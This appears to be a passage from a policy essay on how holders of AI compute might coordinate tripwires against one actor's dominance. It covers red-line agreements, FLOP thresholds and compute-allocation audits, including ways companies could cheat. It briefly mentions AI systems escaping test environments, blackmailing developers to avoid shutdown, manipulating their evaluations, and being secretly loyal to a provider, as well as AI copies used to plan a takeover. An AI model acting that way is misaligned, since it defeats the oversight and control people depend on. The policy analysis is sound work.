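An experiment on global-games theory found a much smaller effect of publicity. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) reported only small differences between common and private information. The 2001 working paper describes sessions with 345 students in groups of 15 in Frankfurt and Barcelona. Students chose between a safe payoff of 20 or 50 points and a risky one of Y points, which they received only if enough others also took the risk. Y varied between 10 and 90, and fewer people had to take the risk for it to succeed when Y was higher. Everyone saw Y in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each student saw a private number within 10 points of it.

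In the most common version with a safe payoff of 20, the uniform-belief rule predicts that groups will start to succeed when Y reaches 44, where success requires nine of the 15 members. On average, groups with private information started to succeed at 44.2, and groups with public information at 40.5, where success requires ten. Across all versions, public information lowered the starting point by 2.45 points, which made success about three percentage points more likely. A single value of Y separated failures from successes in 24 of 26 cases with public information, compared with nine of 24 with private information.

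The students took more risks than the theory predicts. With a safe payoff of 50, groups with public information succeeded once Y reached about 53, so they gave up a certain 50 points for a chance at 53. Their choices fit the assumption that each student expected every other to take the risk with a probability of about two thirds, an estimate that Heinemann and colleagues made only after seeing the data. That would be enough for the ten holders, who need about 54%. But each student made 160 decisions and saw the results after every round, whereas the holders would probably get one attempt. No group settled on an outcome that required more than 12 of its 15 members.

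The two sets of results probably differ because "private" meant different things. The butcher could not tell whether the baker had heard anything, while Heinemann's students all knew that everybody had a number within 10 points of the truth. If all the holders are openly watching the same data centres, they resemble the students, and publishing an official count may change little. If the evidence comes from one informant in one country, they are closer to the butcher and the baker, and publishing it could change a great deal.

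### Not knowing where the danger starts

A public chip count can be exact even if nobody knows how many chips would make the actor unstoppable. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this kind of uncertainty in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Their players could contribute money to a common total, and they all suffered a loss if it fell short of a threshold. When players knew the threshold, they almost always avoided the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold.

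A made-up example shows why uncertainty about the threshold weakens a tripwire. Ten players each lose 15 unless they jointly contribute 100. If the others have given 90, the last player should pay 10 to avoid losing 15. But if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150, each unit paid lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth 0.15 to the player, so nobody pays. Paying is worthwhile only if the range is narrower than 15 units, because each unit then saves more than it costs. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg found such a dividing line in the laboratory. Groups often avoided the loss when uncertainty was below that line and nearly always suffered it when uncertainty was above it.

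These experiments are about climate, and the loss in them happened without an opponent, but they expose a weakness in declared thresholds. Suppose the holders promise to act when the actor controls 40% of the world's AI chips, and all of them know that nothing irreversible happens at 40%. A holder may then reason that the point of no return is probably at 55% or 60%, so it can safely let this crossing pass. Agreeing on an exact number removes the uncertainty about when the others will act, but holders are still tempted to wait because they don't know when acting becomes necessary.

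### From a reading to a response

A tripwire measurement leads to a response only if somebody publishes it and the holders notice it, believe it and understand it in the same way.

*Beyond unison*, a paper on making music together, summarises a formal result that people can act much as they would with common knowledge, even without certainty, if they have common *p*-belief with *p* close to 1. Common *p*-belief means that everyone believes something with a probability of at least *p*, everyone believes with at least that probability that everyone does, and so on.

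In the ten-holder example, small doubts add up quickly. Suppose the reading is public, stopping the actor takes six holders, and every holder that notices, believes and correctly understands the reading will join. If each of the other nine has a 90% chance of doing each of these three things, all independently, then on average 73% of them will join, and a holder that joins has a 93% chance of success. If each chance is 80%, only 51% will join on average, and the chance of success drops to 53%. That is below the 60% a holder needs, so even a holder that fully believes the reading should stay out, and the others can work this out too.

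Secrecy can keep common knowledge from forming. The actor may hide its chips, or a government that has found them may refuse to publish the finding because it wants to protect its informant. The government can brief its allies one by one, but then each ally knows only about its own briefing. A fixed publication date helps, because all the holders then notice a missing reading on the same day.

A figure on an inspectorate's website is available to everyone, but each minister might still wonder whether the others have seen it. Reading it aloud at a meeting they all attend would settle that. An actor with capable AI could make the real figure harder to notice by flooding the same channels with hundreds of imitation reports, each with a slightly different figure.

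Belief in the report is probably the easiest target. If the inspectorate reports 41% and the actor publishes its own audit showing 38%, the audit can work without convincing anyone, because a holder that trusts the inspectorate completely will still stay out if it thinks that five of the other nine have doubts. Forged statements could have the same effect. A convincing fake video of one foreign minister questioning the count might last only a day before the ministry denied it, but a day may be enough if the holders were supposed to move together that morning. Digital signatures would let everyone check that a report came from the inspectorate, but not that the inspectorate counted correctly. A fake alarm might also lure one holder into acting alone, and after two or three fake alarms the others would be slower to believe a real one.

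Holders may understand a tripwire differently even when they all accept its threshold. One may count the chips the actor owns and another the chips it rents, and some may take a reading just above the threshold for a measurement error. They may also agree that the actor has crossed the line but disagree about whether that means cutting off supplies immediately or calling a meeting.

They could practice this by publicly acknowledging every reading, including the uneventful ones, and saying what they think it means. When the tripwire went off, each would have a record of the others noticing, accepting and interpreting the same figures. But the actor would have that record too. Like Cason and Mui's rulers, it could use the record to choose its targets, starting with whichever holder was slow to acknowledge or vague about the consequences.

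## Agreeing on the line before anyone crosses it

### While nobody knows who will lead

Holders agree more easily on a limit while they don't know whom it will bind, which is one reason to choose the line now rather than wait until some actor looks dangerous.

Suppose that, without a line, one of the ten holders will become dominant. A line would cost that holder the 10 it would have gained from dominance, and would be worth 2 to each of the others. A holder that puts its own chance of becoming dominant at p does better with the line if

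2(1 − p) > 10p,

which holds whenever p is below one in six. If every holder has the same 10% chance, the line is worth 0.8 to each of them on average, and all ten accept it. If one holder pulls ahead and has a 30% chance, the line costs it 1.6 on average, so it refuses. The other nine, who share the remaining 70%, still gain about 1.07 each and can go ahead without it. They may have more trouble if the leader is a company, because they may need the help of its home government, which could expect to benefit from the company's lead.

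Countries no longer have equal chances of dominating AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers in the United States and China build most of the most capable general-purpose models. Other governments can be fairly sure that a limit on dominance would never bind them, while the US and Chinese governments can see that it might.

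The other reason to settle a line early is that bargaining takes time. If stopping the actor takes six of the ten holders today and one more every three months, then after a year of talks it will take all ten, and the holders would need almost complete confidence in one another. The blogger thezvi similarly argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without groundwork for slowing AI development, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to do it by much worse means.

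### Drawing a line in ignorance

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. They were split on whether to draw red lines for AI that automates AI research, and even supporters saw problems with them. These red lines concern safety rather than domination. Eleven of the researchers were current or former employees of leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and five were elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Since 182 people were invited, those who accepted may be unusually interested in the subject.

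Timing was one problem. A participant said that a line set too early could hold back useful work, while one set too late would be useless. Another thought AI might reach any capability chosen now without much happening, which would make the line look silly.

Others worried about precision. "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it, a forecasting researcher told them. A test score is easy to check, but people fear AI that improves itself beyond human control, and they would struggle to say exactly when that had begun. A line against domination has the same weakness, because its holders can count chips, but the danger they fear is a lead they cannot reverse.

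A former employee of a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". For ten wary holders, trustworthiness probably matters more than intelligence, because each needs a rule whose outcome it can predict and expect the others to predict. Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. Compulsory reporting would let the holders see an actor's lead growing, but each would still have to decide alone when it was too large.

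Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, now wants to slow the development of AI, but he thinks doing so in 2023 would have made little sense. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that models were then too weak to act coherently in the world, so safety researchers would have learned little in the extra time. This is a good argument against stopping early, but a weaker one against agreeing early on when to stop. In 2023, AI companies could have set a threshold well above their models' abilities and carried on working.

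The objection that early lines block useful work is also weaker against a limit on dominance, because a ban on one company owning half of the world's chips leaves those chips for others, while a ban on a capability keeps everyone from using it. A harder problem is that people drawing a line early may not know how a company will gain its lead. A limit on the computing power used to train a model, drawn up in 2023, would have missed a company that pulled ahead by using far more computing power on each task after training.

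### Six attempts

Almost everything known about agreeing on AI red lines in advance comes from debates about safety.

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety met in Beijing and issued five red lines for AI. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) holds that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its makers or regulators about its ability to do any of these. The scientists wanted tests for all five before there was a meaningful risk of crossing any of them, and wanted developers to bear the burden of proof.

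Two months later, at the AI Seoul Summit, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and 27 countries and the European Union signed a separate ministerial statement, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Each company could choose its own thresholds for intolerable risk and later revise them.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to go further and reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable" lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people backed the call at its launch in September 2025, including the physics laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not sign, according to Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis*, although an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech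 Zaremba, did.

CIVICUS Lens' *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* describes the campaign's intended route. States might endorse first proposals at a summit in India in 2026, discuss them more widely at a UN meeting in Geneva, and begin work on a UN resolution by the end of the year.

As of early December 2026, there is still no agreement. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). But President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage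 AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop such a framework within a year. Even if they do, they will be almost a year late by the campaign's timetable, and the framework might not include any red lines.

At the Athens Roundtable, a conference in London in December 2025, the 76 experts in the closed session on red lines discussed dangers ranging from biological weapons to political surveillance. The lines they proposed won notable support but not full consensus. According to The Future Society, they broadly agreed that writing safeguards into procurement rules, financing arrangements and sector regulations was more practical than waiting for an ambitious treaty. They also discussed having licensed private inspectors check AI models against limits set by governments.

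In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". It probably does, since signatories can see each other's names, but they learn only that many insiders want to be able to slow down, not when they would do it.

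The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, followed on 29 September, a week after Trump's speech. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

| Attempt | What would show a crossing | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS statement, March 2024 | Tests that scientists still had to develop | No access to global markets without regulation that passes an international audit |
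| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Thresholds that each company sets for itself | Whatever the company's own policy promises, such as OpenAI's halt to development |
| Global Call, September 2025 | Left to later negotiation | Enforcement of an unspecified kind |
| Athens Roundtable, December 2025 | Capability triggers that participants did not define | Tighter restrictions or a halt; under one proposal, possible loss of an operating licence |
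| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | No trigger | No response, only a request for the tools to make one possible |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Outside audits, with standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | No response among the steps announced in December |

Only the Seoul commitments have led to thresholds with responses attached. Even there, each company sets its own thresholds, measures whether it has crossed them and decides how to respond. The other signatories have not promised to act if it crosses one. Such promises therefore do little to help ten holders predict each other's behaviour.

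### Can a vague line create common knowledge?

In the online discussion after the launch of the Global Call, a critic objected that hardly any of the campaign's examples were red lines, because a red line should have a recognisable trigger followed by drastic action. The list included mass surveillance, but governments already use AI for that, and nobody could say whether the time for drastic action had come. The critic made up three more prohibitions in the same style, including one on AI that threatens the jobs of a substantial part of the population, and argued that the campaign's wording gave no way to tell the bad examples from the good ones. The critic also suspected that people with very different policies in mind had signed the same text. If so, the long list of signatories created hardly any common knowledge about what they wanted.

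The organisers replied that the call was a first step and that the exact lines would come later. They had kept it broad on purpose, and had not made human extinction its central message because most heads of state and organisations would then have refused to sign. They also rejected the idea that a red line needs a natural threshold. Aviation regulators tolerate a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours, and the organisers argued that having a number matters more than whether it has one zero more or fewer. A technical body could set the numbers for AI and update them as the science improved, without reopening the treaty.

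The organisers are right that a threshold can be arbitrary, because agreeing on a number can be enough to make it a focal point. The comparison with aviation is less convincing. Jackson and colleagues note that aerospace engineers can specify beforehand how a system might fail, which nobody can yet do for general-purpose AI. Aviation authorities can also ground an aircraft.

The critic has the better case on common knowledge. If all ten holders signed the Global Call, each would know that the others opposed unacceptable risks from AI, but none would know what the others would do when a particular company passed a particular size. Leaving the number to a technical body also postpones the hardest bargaining. If the body chooses it after one actor has pulled ahead, the members will know whom each number would bind and will argue accordingly.

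A call that named a numerical threshold and a punishment would have attracted fewer signatures, and breadth was a reasonable choice for a campaign trying to put an issue on the agenda. But a resistance pact that needs six of ten holders would do better with six that have accepted the same specific trigger than with ten that have agreed only to vague wording.

### Negotiating when to brake

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, thinks rivals can agree on a trigger without trusting each other. She formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that Washington and Beijing will not soon agree on privacy, censorship or military AI, but that neither benefits if AI systems escape human control or enable a biological catastrophe.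 She argues that they should negotiate when to brake rather than how fast AI should advance.

Wagman proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs that come before a dangerous capability, such as a rapid rise in AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by AI to manipulate its evaluations, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. If the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or stop before the capability arrived. Wagman accepts that neither side could verify the other's compliance perfectly, but she wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better strategy.

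This comes closer to a working tripwire than any of the six attempts, because it sets a warning that comes before the danger and ties a response to it. It still lacks numerical thresholds and an adjudicator. Whether capabilities are outpacing safeguards is a matter of judgement, and Washington and Beijing would have to agree on it at about the same time, while each had reason to suspect the other's motives.

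Several of Wagman's signs would also help reveal an actor seeking dominance, which might well buy chips at an unusual rate, hand its research over to AI and become more secretive. But her reason for expecting an agreement, that both governments lose if AI escapes control, does not apply to domination, where only one of them loses.

### Why so few lines limit power

The IDAIS scientists did include a line on power, but it applies to AI systems that seek power for themselves. A company that used an obedient AI to take over a country would not cross it. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, complained that "a handful of men have almost unlimited power over AI" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). But his examples of AI that is "too powerful" were a system that escapes its testing environment and one that blackmails its developers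 to avoid being switched off.

Some proposed lines would restrict tools that an actor could use to dominate others. At the Athens Roundtable, participants wanted to forbid AI that monitors people for their political beliefs, and they called systems secretly loyal to their provider unacceptable. At a New York forum in September 2026, ministers and UN officials urged states to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons that November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Such bans would make it harder to seize power, but they would not limit how far one company or state could get ahead of the rest.

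National rules have the same gap. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer of their own, including the European Union. These jurisdictions prohibit uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as they prohibit capabilities, so enforcement has to wait for harm. An actor can build an overwhelming lead without doing anything forbidden, and by the time it abuses that lead, nobody may be able to enforce the rules. Only 22% of all the provisions Schwab and colleagues found were in binding law.

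The gap probably exists because the people whose agreement matters most would be limiting themselves. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* work for the companies that a limit on dominance would bind, and Trump told the UN that the United States would seek to keep its lead. A safety agreement can also protect a leader. Amodei recommends coordinated pacing partly because it would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China has called the campaign a "Cold War tactic". Even if the companies' safety concerns are sincere, as Wagman believes, a rule that slows everyone equally preserves the leader's advantage.

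Governments that fear dependence on the leaders in AI have mostly responded by trying to build their own capacity. President Macron told the UN that every region should develop its own computing power and AI models. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. Such capacity could make its holders stronger, but it would not establish when they should act together.

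The closest parallel to the ten holders' problem is an attempt by employees to coordinate. After Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the US Department of War, and while OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept it, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting limits on military AI. They accused officials of playing the companies off against each other, a tactic that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. This is Weingast's divide-and-conquer game, and the signatories tried to win it by making their intentions public. But they could speak only for themselves, and the decision to accept or refuse the arrangement was up to their employers.

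Governments without a leading AI company have the clearest interest in a limit on dominance, and they could agree on one without the United States or China. The limit's force would depend on whether they controlled something the leaders could not replace. The Netherlands, whose government published the September call for oversight, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips.

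## Compute thresholds

People who design tripwires for AI tend to start with compute because it is easier to track than algorithms. Advanced AI chips come from a short supply chain that relies on ASML's machines. A handful of firms, led by Nvidia, design nearly all of these chips, and one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of them. The chips must be shipped, housed, powered and cooled, and anyone with access to the records can add up the computation they perform. A better algorithm has none of these properties, and an engineer can memorize it and carry it across a border.

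A compute threshold can apply to the number of operations used to train one model, the number of chips a company or country controls (as in the earlier example of a limit at 40% of the world's AI chips), or the fraction of its chips that a company uses to improve AI. A company can exceed one of these thresholds while staying far below another. For example, a company with few chips of its own can rent enough for one enormous training run, while a company with more chips than all its rivals combined may use most of them to serve customers.

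### Operations in one training run

Several AI laws set thresholds by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a computer performs, used to train a model. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents, though it may argue that the model is less capable than presumed. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same FLOP threshold, as did a 2023 federal reporting rule that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

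A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the race to superintelligence, sets much lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24.

The limits are easier to compare in chip time. An Nvidia H100 chip, the usual unit, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that.

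| Limit (FLOP) | What crossing it brings | Time with 10,000 H100s | Time with 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring, in MIRI's draft | 42 minutes | 25 seconds |
| 10^24 | A ban, in MIRI's draft | 2.9 days | 42 minutes |
| 10^25 | Extra duties in the EU | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 | Transparency duties in California and New York | 9.5 months | 2.9 days |

A company with a million such chips could pass the European threshold in less than a day. That doesn't matter much if regulators only use thresholds to choose which models to examine, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* defends them as an initial filter of that kind. But it makes thresholds nearly useless against domination, because the aspiring dominant actor and every other holder with a serious AI programme would trigger the tripwire.

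MIRI's draft agreement would limit everyone to far less training compute than today's best models used, so no signatory could get ahead by training a bigger one. The limits only work if nobody has a secret cluster, so the draft also requires monitoring of every group of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Unlike most proposals for compute limits, the draft also has an enforcement article.

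### Why the operation count became a weaker guide

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5 a year, a common estimate, then a model that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 takes about 2.3 × 10^23 in 2026. A developer could match it while staying far below the European threshold, and even legally under MIRI's ban. A fixed threshold therefore permits more capable models each year, and lowering it annually would mean renegotiating it annually.

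Developers have also changed how they use these operations. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, they train it further by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which shows how well a model compresses text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, responds that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. An operation count can include that stage, as California's does, but two models with the same total may still differ greatly depending on how their developers divided it between the two stages.

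Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) list several loopholes in legal compute thresholds. Developers can use more compute at run time, after training, as Tillman described. They can also fine-tune or enlarge an existing model, or use distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Splitting the work into stages can also keep a developer below a threshold. A developer that spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on a model and later spends the same again on extending it has passed 10^25, but a regulator who starts a new count for the second stage will see two runs below the threshold. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 tried to close the distillation loophole by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million.

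Distillation should worry the ten holders less than it worries safety regulators, because a company that copies the leader's model narrows the leader's advantage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether Chinese and open-model companies can stay competitive this way. They are far behind, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. *Small models, big threats* (2026) describes hazards from models that need little compute. These should also worry the holders less, because such a model may be all a fraudster needs, but an actor trying to overpower everyone else would want to run strong AI on a huge scale. The loophole that should worry the holders most is heavier use of compute at run time, because it favours whoever has the most chips.

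The operation count also fails as a public signal because AI companies don't publish it. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that the companies could do so right away, since they already know the numbers. Until they do, outsiders have only estimates, and ten holders with ten different estimates are in the same position as Heinemann's students with their private numbers.

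### Counting what a company does with its chips

Even a perfect limit on training runs would not restrict the research done between them. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that better algorithms would then accumulate unused, and could produce a burst of progress when the next run starts or leak to a competitor. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI companies to slow down. The paper proposes that these companies regularly report how they divide their compute and that outside auditors check the reports.

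Some data on AI companies' compute use is already public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three figures for the public to follow, alongside the amount of AI research that AI does and how well people oversee AI agents.

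Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worked out the procedure in November:

1. The company logs every job on its chips: who started it, on which type of chip, when, with which model and with what code or data. A research job also carries a pointer to any AI agent that launched it and to any jobs it launched in turn.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-hours, and estimates how much compute stood idle.
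3. It sorts the jobs into capability research and everything else, with AI doing some of the sorting and people the rest.
4. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, together with its conversion ratios, an estimate of its error and descriptions of about 30 projects that it has classed as not advancing capabilities. It picks these at random, with bigger projects more likely to come up.
5. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

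Their worked example starts with a company that puts two thirds of its compute into capabilities, then shifts most of that elsewhere:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that also feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Systems that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

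The customer traffic in the second row counts towards capabilities because the company learns from it. The "before" column is invented, but it is close to what Anthropic's filing shows.

Dean and Larsen want the figures published where false reports are punished, first in the safety framework that California already requires and later in financial disclosures, where lying has legal consequences.

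### What counts as capability research

This scheme depends almost entirely on the third step. Dean and Larsen count any compute that has a positive effect on capabilities, even if the same work also makes AI safer. They admit they can't define this precisely, but think the exact definition is unimportant as long as a company can't use its exempt compute to advance capabilities by much. That condition is hard to meet, because a company under a cap would look for exempt work that does advance capabilities.

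Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition on which reasonable experts would usually agree, and under which limiting capability work slows AI down even if companies relabel their projects. Counting all of a company's work would meet both requirements, but they reject this because companies could not spend the rest of their compute on safety, and because it would restrict outside access to models, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. They instead exempt some narrow kinds of safety work and product development, and err on the side of counting too much. They would drop the exemptions if auditors struggled to apply them.

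Soon after the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, and publish the results and most of the code from that research. An auditor would then only need to check that the work is public. A company that used the safety compute for capabilities would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Companies might keep their best code out of these experiments, which would make the safety research less useful, so the group would start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it if all went well.

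How much the boundary matters depends on how far safety and capability research overlap. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between capabilities, safety and customers. The company loses little by promising a constant share to safety in advance, unless safety work also advances capabilities. In the model, taking the extra safety compute from customers early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. The ten holders should not accept this approach, even though it lowers the modelled risk, because the company keeps for itself every chip it withdraws from customers.

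These classifications also miss a use of compute that matters a great deal for domination. Suppose an aspiring dominant actor set a million copies of its best model to work on hacking rivals, influencing officials and planning a takeover. This work would not count as capability research under Dean and Larsen's definition, because it doesn't improve AI. The research share might even fall, which could reassure a holder reading the disclosure. To catch this use, the disclosure would need a separate line for everything the actor runs for its own purposes, and auditors would need to be willing to ask what those purposes were.

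### Cheating, and an error of 6%

According to Lifland, a company can mislead auditors about the compute they can see or do forbidden work on compute they can't. Dean and Larsen list seven attacks on their own scheme and concede that the basic version would not hold up during a real slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They worry most about companies using outside compute and misclassifying capability work. Neither requires an outright lie. For example, an engineer can misclassify a project while honestly believing that it is mainly about safety.

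Outside compute is hard to monitor because much of it looks like ordinary business. Another firm can use a company's public model to generate training data, filter it and sell it back. The company can also train on its own customers' conversations or do its research with a competitor's model. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data, with compliance checked through interviews with whistleblowers and by auditors who have the same access as privileged employees. When a company guarantees customers that it stores none of their data, auditors have no transcripts to inspect. The company's own researchers could use such an account, and auditors would have to identify the real customer from billing records and traffic patterns.

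With further auditing measures, Dean and Larsen think the error could fall to about 6%, even if a company tries hard to cheat. If that means 6% of the research share, a company that reports 15% might be at 16%, which hardly matters. If it means six percentage points of all compute, the company might be at 21% and doing 40% more research than it admits. For a company with 500,000 H100s, six percentage points is 30,000 chips, enough for a 10^25 FLOP training run in ten days. Dean and Larsen reached the 6% figure by argument, and nobody has yet tested the audits on a company that was cheating.

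They list other dangers that no log would reveal, such as executives who lie and conspiracies that executives don't know about. They also expect the requirement to make chief executives and boards check their own companies more carefully, to avoid accidentally signing a false statement. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This would be a serious test of the idea, though the evaluators would be there at the company's invitation.

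Auditing between hostile states is harder, because neither wants the other's inspectors reading its logs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a first design for this situation and puts the privacy of AI users near the top of its requirements. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, finds that such tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, sending inspectors and watching the buildings by satellite.

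### A cap on research compute

A disclosure becomes a tripwire once someone sets a numerical threshold for it. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean propose that companies spend no more than 15% of their compute on capability research from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. For comparison, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate that making companies wait before using new models in their own research would cause a delay of about four months.

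Larsen and Dean don't think a year is enough. They would use it to negotiate something more durable, and say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan. The AI Futures Project had also noted that under any constant percentage, most of the extra time comes early, while the AI is still fairly weak, but people would want it late, when mistakes are more serious and stronger AI could help with safety research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would make the limit conditional. Companies would have an incentive to move resources out of automated AI research only after that research had passed a danger threshold, and could put them into serving users and building applications.

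All of these caps concern safety, and a cap that treats every company alike does little to stop one company pulling ahead of the rest. Suppose the aspiring dominant actor has 40% of the world's compute and uses 15% of it for research, the most the cap allows. Its research then uses 6% of the world's compute. If a holder with 5% of the world's compute ignores the cap and uses 64% of its share for research, that is only 3.2% of the world's compute. The cap slows the actor down, which gives the holders time, but the actor could still have the fastest research programme in the world without breaking any rule.

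### One actor's share of the world's compute

A limit on one actor's share of the world's compute comes closer to what the ten holders fear. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) explains that compute translates into power because, as AI improves, more compute means more AI researchers, more simultaneous experiments, and more AI workers in the economy and, if needed, the military. A limit on share also stays useful longer than a limit on the number of operations, because algorithmic improvements that everyone adopts don't change anyone's share. Inspectors would need to know only where the chips are and who controls them, which is much easier to establish than what the chips are computing.

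The holders would still need to estimate the total amount of AI compute in the world, which depends on how they weigh one chip against another. Suppose the actor has 2 million new chips and 1 million old ones, out of a world total of 4 million new and 6 million old. If a new chip counts as two old ones, the actor has 5 million units out of 14 million, or 36%. If it counts as five, the actor has 11 million out of 26 million, or 42%. With a threshold of 40%, only the second ratio would set off the tripwire. Both ratios could be right, because a new chip may be twice as fast at one kind of work and five times as fast at another. The ratio varies especially widely for chips that Nvidia designed to fall just under American export limits. The holders would have to agree on a ratio, and on a rule for adding new chips to the list, before they knew whom the ratio favoured.

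The world's stock of chips also grows quickly, so an old count can mislead. If the stock doubles in a year and an actor that starts with 25% buys 60% of the new chips, it finishes with 42.5%. Its share of new purchases would have shown the trend months earlier. Public companies disclose some of their large orders (Anthropic's filing details about $800 billion in chip contracts), and the chipmakers know the rest. The holders could therefore watch orders as an early warning and base the tripwire itself on installed stock.

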